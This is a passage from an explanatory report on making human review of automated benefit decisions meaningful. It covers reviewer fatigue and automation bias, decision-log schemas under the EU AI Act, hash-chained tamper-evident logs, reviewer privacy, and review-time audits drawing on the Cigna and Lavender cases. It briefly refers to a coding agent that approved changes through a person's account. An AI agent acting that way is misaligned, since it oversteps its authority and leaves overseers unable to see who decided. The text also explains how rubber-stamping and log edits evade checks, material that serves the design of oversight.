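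When the wait happens probably matters more than how long it lasts. If the office blocks the "approve" button after the recommendation has appeared, the reviewer spends the wait looking at the model's conclusion. If it delays the recommendation instead, the reviewer has only the file to look at during the wait.

A five-minute minimum would prevent a reviewer from clearing 20 files in ten minutes, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone reads a file that takes 12.5 minutes. A 12-minute minimum would delay fast readers and short files. Any minimum has to apply to both approvals and rejections, or it will bias the decisions, just as requiring reasons for only one of them would. A minimum also makes the recorded times harder to interpret, since a decision after five minutes and ten seconds may show only that the button had become active.

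### Breaks, rotation and dull work

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts that spread long-running or high-stakes oversight across several people. They base these measures on the psychology of fatigue and research on older kinds of automation, but do not test them. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which refusals declined over a session, but that test did not include breaks.

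A ten-minute break after every five files takes half an hour of each reviewer's five hours, which reduces the office's review capacity by 10%. To keep 15 minutes per file, the office would have to lower its monthly cap from 2,000 cases to 1,800. If it kept the cap at 2,000, reviewers would have 13.5 minutes per file, and the breaks might do more harm than good.

One kind of rotation gives reviewers some cases without a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who only check a machine's work lose the skill they need to check it. If two of each reviewer's 20 daily files came without the model's output, the office's reviewers would decide 200 cases a month unaided and be regularly reminded what it is like to judge a case unprompted.

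The best information on what this sort of work is like over time comes from the eight university tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues. They found the workload bearable, though one compared the work to a chore. After about two months, the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could filter the students' conversations by length, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and read comments on their own feedback. The researchers also made their only update to the chat assistant at that time, so that the tutors could see an effect.

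The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose stimulating conversations, and the sharing page, which one of them said created a sense of community. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes, and the eighth reported no change. But their sense of connection to other people mostly stayed the same or fell. Faas and colleagues suspect the sharing page had made the tutors notice what was missing. The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and the study measured how the work felt but not how many errors they caught.

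Some of this doesn't transfer to a gate. The tutors reviewed a selection of conversations afterwards and could skip dull ones, but somebody has to review all of the office's 2,000 cases. The office could let reviewers choose the order of the day's files, but not which files they get. The tutors also suggested grouping similar conversations and commenting on them together. At a gate, that would save effort, but cases would not get the individual consideration that the law expects.

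The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another, and several asked for one. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave, because an interface can only display a standard. If the benefits office hasn't settled whether one month of overtime ends a claim, two careful reviewers can decide identical files differently without either being wrong.

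### Protection for reviewers who disagree

In practice, the independence that the law requires depends on the reviewer's pay, targets and exposure to blame. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and making sure that the reviewer doesn't benefit from an approval. They base this partly on an account of oversight in which the overseer must want to do the job well and be rewarded by the organisation for doing so. The advice is sensible, but it comes from reasoning about motives rather than from a trial.

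The office should let reviewers reject a recommendation without a supervisor's consent and should leave the number of rejections out of appraisals. A target for rejections would be as bad as a target for approvals, because a reviewer could meet it by picking files to reject regardless of their merits. If supervisors want to check decisions, they should sample approvals and rejections in the same way.

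Reviewers also need protection from blame for the system's errors, which Green thinks falls on them too easily. In one case he describes, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a clearly wrong match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had put the system's error rate at 96%. Green concedes that the investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen to use a tool that was nearly always wrong. A reviewer who expects to take the blame alone has good reason to keep a tidy record, even if doing so doesn't help them judge the case well.

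### Whether any design can rescue the step

Green doubts that any of this will be enough. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require the human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, though most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be right three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

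Much of this evidence comes from experiments and court records, but Green's more general argument is theoretical and comes from Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" for industrial operators. Organisations adopt a system because it outperforms people, then ask people to find its mistakes, which is harder than doing the original task. Green concludes that human oversight gives false comfort, helps agencies adopt bad algorithms and shifts the blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and democratic approval before using it.

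Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who approve a machine's work for long periods lose the attention, skill and awareness the job requires. They cite research on people who use AI for their own tasks, software developers' accounts of reviewing agents, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. An essay writer who delegates the writing is in a different position from a reviewer reading a claimant's file, so the essay evidence applies to reviewers only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, but the short experiments described above can't confirm or refute a decline that takes months.

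They also describe a feedback loop that would matter to the benefits office. If the office retrains its model on reviewers' approvals, and reviewers approve 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations, the model learns from 150 human-approved errors. The loop is hypothetical, and the office can break it by treating approvals as correct answers only if someone has checked them separately.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that the systems are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that these won't solve the problem because no review screen can make up for reviewers who are exhausted or lack the right expertise.

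Both papers leave room for design to help. Green accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve their work with algorithms, and he cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining measures, especially those that don't depend on the reviewer's alertness at the time, such as breaks and separate roles. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that organisations have to design people's skills, technology and working conditions together. On that view, the failure of one interface in one experiment doesn't show that oversight fails. But any bad result could be excused this way, since something else could always have been designed better, and Gaube and colleagues have yet to show that a full combination works.

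A better reply to Green is that the difficulty depends on the task. Many of his examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a judge can't look that up. Whether a claimant earned more than the limit in May is usually in the file, so checking can be easier than doing the model's whole job, and explanations helped when that was true. The Detroit arrest shows that people can still fail to check something checkable. Even so, the office should expect most from its reviewers where a document settles the question, and should be wary of gates where the recommendation is a forecast.

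Green's demand for evidence applies either way. Before the office relies on its gate, it should test the complete step for several weeks on old files whose outcome it has since established, using the real caseload and screen. If the reviewers still approve most of the wrong recommendations, the office can't use their presence to justify the model and must improve the model or stop using it.

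## What the log records and how it is protected

The office can use a trial on old files to see how well its reviewers perform before relying on them. Once the gate is in use, the evidence comes from the decision records, and nobody can add a field to a record from last year. The office therefore has to settle its schema, the list of fields in every record, before the first real case.

### Fields for timing, outcome and operator input

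An auditor wants to find out whether a person acted before the decision took effect, whether that person examined the case, and whether their judgement could change the outcome. Each field in the benefits office's schema helps answer at least one of these questions.

| Group | Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the case joined the queue, and its deadline | Was the reviewer working under a backlog? |
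| Timing | When the reviewer opened it | How long could the review have lasted? |
| Timing | When each document was on the screen | Which evidence came up before the answer? |
| Timing | When the recommendation appeared | Did the reviewer judge the case first? |
| Timing | When the reviewer submitted each answer | Did a person act before the effect? |
| Timing | When the software ran the action | Did a person act before the effect? |
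| Outcome | The exact proposal, its reasons and its hash | What did the reviewer accept or reject? |
| Outcome | Versions of the model, the software and the file | Which model made an error, and on what evidence? |
| Outcome | Final state: approved, changed, rejected or expired | Did a person decide, or did time run out? |
| Outcome | Final decision, and whether it differs from the recommendation | Did the reviewer change the result? |
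| Outcome | What the payment system did | Did the answer take effect? |
| Operator input | Account and method of signing in | Who answered? |
| Operator input | Role, powers and training on that date | Did the reviewer have the authority and competence? |
| Operator input | First choice, final choice and any edits | Did the reviewer form a view and then change it? |
| Operator input | Reason | Which fact decided the case? |
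| Operator input | Material displayed | Could the reviewer have known the relevant facts? |

The software should store times and let the auditor calculate durations from them. If a record holds only "review time: 14 minutes", nobody can check how the program arrived at 14. The software should also work out whether the decision differs from the recommendation, because reviewers who have to tick a box for this will sometimes tick the wrong one.

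Log entries for approvals need the same fields as entries for rejections. If an office writes a full entry only when a reviewer intervenes, it will have good evidence about the reviewers who intervene most and almost none about a reviewer who approves everything.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technical gaps it finds in AI Act compliance into types, five of which concern logging. An organisation may fail to capture some events, leave out fields or the link between an output and its input, delete logs too early, log by hand or only for a sample, or fail to tie entries to the version of the system. The accompanying software diagnoses these gaps from an organisation's answers to a questionnaire, so it can catch a stated retention period that is too short, but not a log that stopped unnoticed in March. The benefits office can catch that by comparing the log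 with the payment system's totals. If the payment system stopped 1,750 payments on the model's recommendation last month and the log holds 1,748 approvals, it stopped two payments without a recorded approval.

### One record in full

This invented record uses the screen described earlier, on which the reviewer answers once before the recommendation appears and once after it.

```
DECISION RECORD    gate G-48213    claim C-1077    (all times UTC)

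TIMING
  queued                      Mon  8 June 2026   06:00:12
  deadline                    Fri 26 June 2026   16:00:00
  opened                      Tue  9 June 2026   10:02:05
  application form, p. 1-3    on screen          10:02:05 - 10:05:10
  payslip of 3 May, p. 4      on screen          10:05:10 - 10:06:25
  bank statements, p. 5-10    on screen          10:06:25 - 10:11:40
  employer's letter, p. 11    on screen          10:11:40 - 10:13:35
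  tenancy agreement, p. 12    not opened
  first answer saved                             10:14:20
  recommendation shown                           10:14:21
  final answer saved                             10:16:02
  process resumed                                10:16:03

OUTCOME
  proposal                    stop payment from 1 July 2026
  model's reason              payslip of 3 May, p. 4: earnings above limit
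  proposal hash               a41c...
  versions                    model 4.2, gate software 2.6, file version 7
  state                       REJECTED
  final decision              keep payment
  differs from proposal       yes
  result                      no stop sent; claim active at 10:16:04

OPERATOR INPUT
  account                     R-03, password and phone code
  role on 9 June 2026         claims reviewer; may stop, keep or reduce
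  training                    current-claims course, March 2026
  first choice                keep payment
  reason                      "Letter, p. 11: extra pay in May was a one-off"
  final choice                keep payment
  edits                       none
  displayed                   screen version 3.1; proposal a41c...;
                              listed as not used by the model: p. 11, p. 12;
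                              warnings: none
```

R-03 had the file open for 12 minutes and 15 seconds before giving a first answer, and cited a letter that the model had not used. The rejection reached the payment system while the claim was still listed as active, so an auditor can establish that the answer came in time and changed the result. The evidence that R-03 examined the case is indirect but good, because R-03's reason included a fact from a page that was on the screen.

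R-03 never opened the tenancy agreement, but the record doesn't show whether that matters. If the agreement is on the office's list of documents that a reviewer must consult for this type of case, R-03 skipped a required step.

The result line is as necessary after a rejection as after an approval, because the software could record a rejection and then ignore it.

### What nobody can reconstruct later

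An auditor can recover some missing fields from other records. Personnel files show a reviewer's role and training if the office dates each change, and the payment system keeps its own history.

What the reviewer saw may be impossible to reconstruct later if the office doesn't record it at the time. Suppose the office stored only that R-03 opened the case and kept the payment, and an auditor looks at it nine months later. The file is now at version 12 and includes documents that arrived after the decision. The new screen shows the documents in another order and adds a coloured warning. Model 4.2 may be gone, and even if the office has kept it, a language model may not produce the same reasons twice. R-03 has reviewed about 3,600 other cases since and is unlikely to remember this one. The auditor can see what a reviewer would see today, but that doesn't show what R-03 saw in June.

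The first answer, the reason and the page times are just as hard to recover. A reviewer can write a reason months later, but will do so to defend the decision, with the file open. For Manji's 71 approvals, one extra field recording whether he or the agent had decided would have been enough.

Storing the display takes little space. A text of 3,000 words takes about 18 kilobytes, so full copies of every file for 2,000 cases add about 36 megabytes a month. Recording only "file version 7" takes even less, but it works only as long as the office also keeps version 7. Screenshots are the most faithful record, but they are large and may capture private messages or another claimant's file.

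The page times have to come from the review screen. A server's log can show only that the server sent page 11, which may have failed to load or been hidden behind another window. Even the screen's record can't show whether the reviewer read the page, and the next section discusses how much the times are worth as evidence of reading.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, states in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It adds that logging increases cost and can slow a system down. The office should therefore expect to revise its schema. One way to test it is to invent a complaint after the first month and try to answer it from the records alone. Revising the schema cannot recover displays that were never logged, though, so it makes sense to start by storing more of them than seems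 necessary and cut back later.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires much less of logs than this schema does. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* says these events must help identify when the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

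It makes an exception for remote biometric identification. Article 12(3) sets minimum fields for these systems:

- the start and end, with date and time, of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result, which Article 14(5) requires at least two people to do

These are the only systems for which Article 12 requires the reviewers' names, and the benefits office's system isn't one of them. The list also omits most of what an auditor of a gate would want. The times cover the use of the system, which may differ from the time either reviewer spent comparing faces, and no field records what the reviewers saw or whether either hesitated. An operator could log every required item, including two names for each match, and still have no evidence that either reviewer looked at the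 faces.

Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

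If the office rents its model, the supplier may hold the log entries on model versions and outputs while the office holds those on reviewers. Neither set is a complete decision record on its own, so the office needs a contract that gives it the supplier's entries. Both sides should store the gate's ID so that anyone checking the log can match the two sets.

Six months is far too short a retention period for disputes. The Dutch authority fined Uber years after the last account closures at issue, and a company that deleted its records after six months would have had none left by then. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a baseline for retention schedules. The benefits office should keep each decision record until the claimant can no longer appeal or sue, and longer if a case is open.

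These duties do not bind the office until 2 December 2027. The amendment that postponed them appears to have left the list in Article 12 unchanged, judging by the text with the new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An office that waits until the deadline to log displays will have no record of earlier ones.

Deployers also need evidence that they have assigned oversight properly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends having a named reviewer, that reviewer's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It describes producing an organisation chart instead as a familiar mistake. The sample record identifies the reviewer by a code and states the reviewer's powers. The gate's written rules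 should set out the trigger and the escalation route, and the record should state which version of those rules applied.

### Where the logging standards stand

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, organisations that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

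Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In October 2025, the European standards bodies set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and agreed to skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). However, a standards catalogue gives publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Both dates fall before the duties apply, but they leave an organisation about half a year to adapt. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists EN 18286, the quality management standard for the Act, as published and the logging standard as still under development.

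The draft standards give some idea of what a gate will have to log. ISO/IEC 24970 lists normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as the three kinds of trigger for a log entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the human oversight trigger as interventions by users or operators. An approval that changes nothing might not count as an intervention, so an office that took the word literally would record only rejections. The summary also lists user IDs among the context to log, but only "where privacy permits", so the standard may not settle whether the office must record who answered.

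CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. Events therefore include a gate that expires because nobody answered and a payment that continues after a rejection. For traceability under Article 12, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement with no information on whether R-03 considered the claimant, because the definition of traceability concerns the system's operation.

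If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the draft also requires the organisation to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A claimant who loses a flat after a wrongly stopped payment may not find the cause for a year, which is another reason to keep logs for more than six months.

A third European draft, prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, deals more directly with the reviewer. Its table of contents, published by the German standards body DIN (2026), lists clauses on overload, testing for automation bias, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. For biometric identification, it adds clauses on reviewers' independence, competence and documentation. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change.

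### Accounts and clocks

Even a perfect log schema can't show who made a decision if two people share an account. Suppose two of the office's reviewers share the login "review-desk" because one of them is waiting for a password. The log shows 40 decisions a day from that account, twice as many as anyone else makes, with overlapping review times. An auditor could reasonably suspect rubber-stamping even if both reviewers worked carefully. If one of them was careless, nobody can tell which. One person with two logins can also pass a gate that requires two people.

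The office should give each reviewer a personal account that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and lock the screen after a few idle minutes so that a colleague can't answer in an open session. It should create the account before the reviewer's first day, since people share logins mostly when getting their own is slow. Software needs its own accounts. If an agent submits an answer that a person has given elsewhere, the record should name both, for example "agent A-2 on behalf of R-03", and link to the message in which R-03 gave the answer.

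Clocks that disagree cause subtler errors in the log. If the server records when R-03 opens a case, but R-03's laptop records the answer and runs three minutes fast, a 40-second approval appears to take 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If the program that stops payments runs on a machine whose clock is a minute slow, a payment can appear to stop before anyone approved the stop, and the auditor will report a breach that never happened.

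The simplest remedy is to have one server stamp every entry with the time it arrives, and to number the entries so that their order doesn't depend on any clock. Page times still have to come from the laptop, so the software should store the laptop's time next to the server's so that the auditor can see the gap. All machines should synchronise with a common time service. The office should also log in UTC, the world reference time, because local time repeats an hour every autumn. On 25 October 2026, clocks in Germany showed 02:30 twice, so a 02:30 entry from an overnight run of payment stops could belong to either hour.

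### A chain of three entries

Anyone who can edit the log can make a bad review look good. For example, if reviewer R-04 approves a stop after 40 seconds and the claimant complains, a manager with access to the database could change the recorded times to make the review look longer.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. The software hashes the text of each entry, as it does for the frozen proposal, but includes the previous entry's hash in the input. The hashes below are invented and shortened; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character strings.

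| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-04 opens case, 10:02:00 | 0000 | 7b1f |
| 2 | R-04 approves stop, 10:02:40 | 7b1f | c93a |
| 3 | Payment stopped, 18:00:00 | c93a | 5e08 |

The manager changes the time in entry 2 to 10:16:40, so that the review seems to have lasted over 14 minutes. When an auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 from the new text, the result is 21d4. The table still contains c93a, so the auditor can detect the edit.

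A better-informed manager replaces c93a with 21d4. Entry 2 now looks right, but entry 3 still gives c93a as the previous hash, which breaks the link between them. If the manager corrects that too, entry 3's stored hash, 5e08, no longer matches the recomputed one, e6b7, so the manager overwrites this last value as well. Every hash in the chain now fits, and an auditor who has only the office's database will find nothing wrong.

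So someone outside the office has to hold the latest hash. If the software sent "3 entries, latest hash 5e08" to the national audit office at 18:05 that day, the auditor can compare 5e08 with the e6b7 now in the database. The manager can't avoid detection by finding a different false text that leads to 5e08, because nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good hash function. The number of entries lets the auditor notice at once if someone has cut entries off the end.

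Each deposited hash covers every earlier entry, so one line per night is enough for the office's whole log. The manager could still rewrite the day's entries before the nightly deposit, and hourly deposits would leave less time to do so. The holder must actually be independent of the manager, because a hash kept in the manager's own mailbox, or by a contractor the manager supervises, adds little protection.

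A mismatch shows that something has changed since the deposit, but not what. The auditor can narrow it down with earlier deposits. If Monday's hash still matches and Tuesday's does not, someone altered an entry from Tuesday. Restoring the original text requires a backup that the manager can't edit. The chain doesn't prevent tampering, so the office still has to restrict who can write to the log, as it does for the checkpoints.

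### Unchanged entries that are false

The chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the software sent the hash. If the laptop's clock was wrong, the chain preserves the wrong time. If a coding agent approved a change through Manji's account, a chain would have protected the entry "approved by the technical lead" as securely as a true one. It would also protect a reason that a reviewer types 20 times a day, and a log entry of "page 11 displayed" when the page failed to load.

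An intact chain gives an auditor reason to rule out later editing, but the entries can be misleading from the start. The manager could tell R-04 to leave every file open for ten minutes before clicking, and the log would then record ten-minute reviews even though nobody had read anything. An auditor should therefore also check the entries against sources that the office's software doesn't write, such as the payment system, door passes or the claimant's own letters.

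### The reviewer's privacy

The log that protects claimants also contains data about reviewers. Every month, the office stores which pages each reviewer had open, and for how many seconds, in about 400 cases. Under the GDPR this is personal data about the reviewer, even with "R-03" in place of a name, because the office can look up who R-03 is.

The office needs a legal basis for collecting data about its reviewers, and consent will rarely be enough, since an employee can't easily refuse an employer. A duty to document decisions, or the office's public task, is a sounder basis. Under the GDPR, the office must also tell reviewers what it records and why, collect no more than that purpose needs, and delete the data when the purpose ends. Page times on the review screen help show that a person examined the case, but webcam pictures or a log of every other program the reviewer opens would be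 very hard to justify. If the office collected page times to prove meaningful input, it can't simply reuse them to rank reviewers for a bonus.

Systematic monitoring of staff will usually require a data protection impact assessment too, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's documentation for it. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system. It is arguable whether that includes reviewers who operate it, but telling them anyway takes little effort. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so an office that trained a model to score its reviewers from their page times would then have a second regulated system.

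Employment law adds limits that vary by country. A German company needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' conduct or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his messages on a work account and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not examined whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. The Court also expects national judges to weigh how far the monitoring went, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and how the employer used the results.

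Claimants may also ask to see the log. In the *Pankki S* case (C-579/21, 2023), a man wanted to know which employees of a Finnish bank had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. For claim C-1077, the office could therefore disclose that a qualified reviewer opened the file on 9 June and which documents were on the screen, without naming R-03.

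These limits suggest treating the log's fields differently. The office can have a separate unit hold the list that links codes to names, so that auditors work with "R-03" and ask for the name only when they need to interview someone. This makes reviewers harder to identify, but with only five of them, colleagues may still guess from the shifts. The office can keep the page-by-page times for six months, which meets the AI Act's minimum if they count as logs of the system, and then keep only the total per document. A court that looks at the case three years later will have less detail than an auditor in the first six months, a loss the office accepts for its staff's sake.

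Deleting an old entry would break every later link in the hash chain, so the office can keep the personal details outside the chain and put only their hash inside. The software adds a long random number to the details before it computes the hash. Without that number, anyone could try all five reviewers' codes and see which one matches the hash. When the details are due for deletion, the office removes both them and the random number, and the chain can still be verified.

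## What review times show

An auditor has to use the timestamps in claim C-1077's decision record to calculate how long each part of the review took. Waiting time runs from when a case joins the queue until a reviewer opens it, which was about 28 hours for this claim. Open time runs from the opening to the final answer, which took R-03 just under 14 minutes. Active time is the part of open time the reviewer spent working on the case.

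Waiting time measures the backlog, not the reviewer's judgement. When an office says each case gets "two days in human review", the case may have spent two days in a queue and ten seconds with a reviewer before the click. If the screen hides the recommendation until the reviewer gives a first answer, the time to that answer is the most useful figure, because the reviewer has only the file to look at.

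Software can only estimate active time. It can count the seconds in which the case is in the front window and the reviewer has recently scrolled, typed or moved the mouse, but the result depends on how long a pause is allowed before the reviewer is treated as absent. A screen with 300 words takes about 75 seconds to read, and a careful reader may need twice as long without touching anything. A one-minute limit would record that reader as absent partway through. A three-minute limit avoids this, but also counts three minutes of activity after a reviewer leaves the desk.

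### The reading-speed test

The auditor can compare review times with how long the material takes to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they need 10 to 17 minutes to read a 3,000-word file.

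If a reviewer's median open time for 3,000-word files is 70 seconds, reading a whole file in that time would require about 2,570 words a minute, more than ten times the average speed. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which participants read paragraphs of around 100 words at a median of 790 words a minute, and the fastest reached 1,652, but people can keep up such speeds only for very short stretches. He also cites earlier work on why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severely losing understanding. Three minutes is therefore a generous minimum for 3,000 words, and nobody could read and understand the whole file in 70 seconds.

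At normal speed, a reviewer can read about 280 words in 70 seconds, which might be the model's recommendation with its reasons, or one page of evidence. Brysbaert points out that anyone who read only the abstract of his 35,000-word article, in 50 seconds, would appear to read 42,000 words a minute. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary similarly leaves most of the material unread.

Several corrections would lengthen the expected time. Long words slow people down, and Brysbaert's formula for English reading speed in words a minute is 238 × 4.6 divided by the average word length in letters. For official correspondence averaging 5.4 letters a word, it gives 203 words a minute, or nearly 15 minutes for the file. Older people and those reading in a second language are also slower. In a 1931 experiment he cites, students reading psychology texts carefully got through 122 words a minute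 and remembered more than those who read as fast as they could, at 212. An auditor who ignores these corrections gives the reviewer the benefit of the doubt, which is right for a test meant to catch only impossible times. The auditor still needs the figure for the right language, since Brysbaert's averages range from 181 words a minute for Arabic to 285 for Italian.

### Two reviewers with the same average

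Suppose reviewers R-02 and R-05 each decided 400 cases last month, all with files of about 3,000 words, and both had an average open time of about 13 minutes. Either of them could still have decided some cases too quickly to have read the file, because an average doesn't show how much the individual times vary.

| Open time | Implied speed (words a minute) | R-02's cases | R-05's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
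| Under 3 minutes | Over 1,000 | 8 | 230 |
| 3 to 10 minutes | 300 to 1,000 | 52 | 40 |
| 10 to 17 minutes | 175 to 300 | 270 | 60 |
| Over 17 minutes | Under 175 | 70 | 70 |

R-05's median review time is 70 seconds. The average is 13 minutes only because R-05 left 70 files open for nearly an hour each, during meetings and lunch. The median can also hide rushed reviews. If R-05 had rushed through 180 cases instead of 230, the median could look normal even though 180 claimants had received about a minute of review each. The auditor should therefore count the cases reviewed in less than the minimum time and look at who the claimants were.

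The auditor can also compare review times for approvals and rejections, for mornings and late afternoons, and for cases where the model was confident and cases where it was not. The last comparison is useful because employers in the ICO's recruitment study tended to neglect low-scoring applicants. Approvals may be quicker for a good reason, such as a form that asks for an explanation only after a rejection.

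Comparing review times with file length is particularly useful, because a reviewer who reads the files will usually take longer over 6,000 words than over 1,000. If reviewer R-05 takes 70 seconds for both, that is probably just the time needed to click through the file.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list that the company accepts for a test or treatment, and flags mismatches for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 cases took ten seconds.

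ProPublica doesn't explain how the 1.2-second figure in the documents was calculated, but another figure in its report also suggests that reviews were very short. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to Cigna's scorecards of how many cases each doctor cleared. If that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. This check requires only the number of decisions and a fair estimate of the hours worked, so an auditor can use it even when the log lacks timestamps.

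Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims, and argued that manual review would be inefficient and require many more doctors. If he is right, any medical judgement went into compiling the list rather than deciding individual claims. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's rules.

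Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often the denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal only a fraction of the errors, because Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal.

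Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, they accuse it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna calls the suit baseless and says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In March 2025, a federal judge let the suit proceed in part but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, giving the plaintiffs a chance to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

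InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. An average time for one route through a process doesn't apply to cases that took another, so every decision record should include the route the case took.

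By August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposes 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, which decides whether they can sue on behalf of other patients. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure still rests on ProPublica's reading of the documents it reviewed. A parallel class action is under way in Connecticut.

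### The 20-second checks reported in Gaza

In the other widely reported case, the review time comes from an officer's memory. According to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at its peak. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One senior officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

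The officers said they checked only whether the target was a man, because the army assumed the militant groups had no women in their ranks. They said the army had approved this after staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct.

The Israeli army (IDF) disputes this account in its published reply to the Guardian, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. The IDF describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

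The 20 seconds are therefore one officer's estimate, which nobody outside the army can check against a log. The two accounts are also partly about different things, because a directive sets out what analysts must do, while the officers describe what they say they did. A record of when each analyst opened and approved each target, and what material was on the screen, would do much to settle that part of the dispute.

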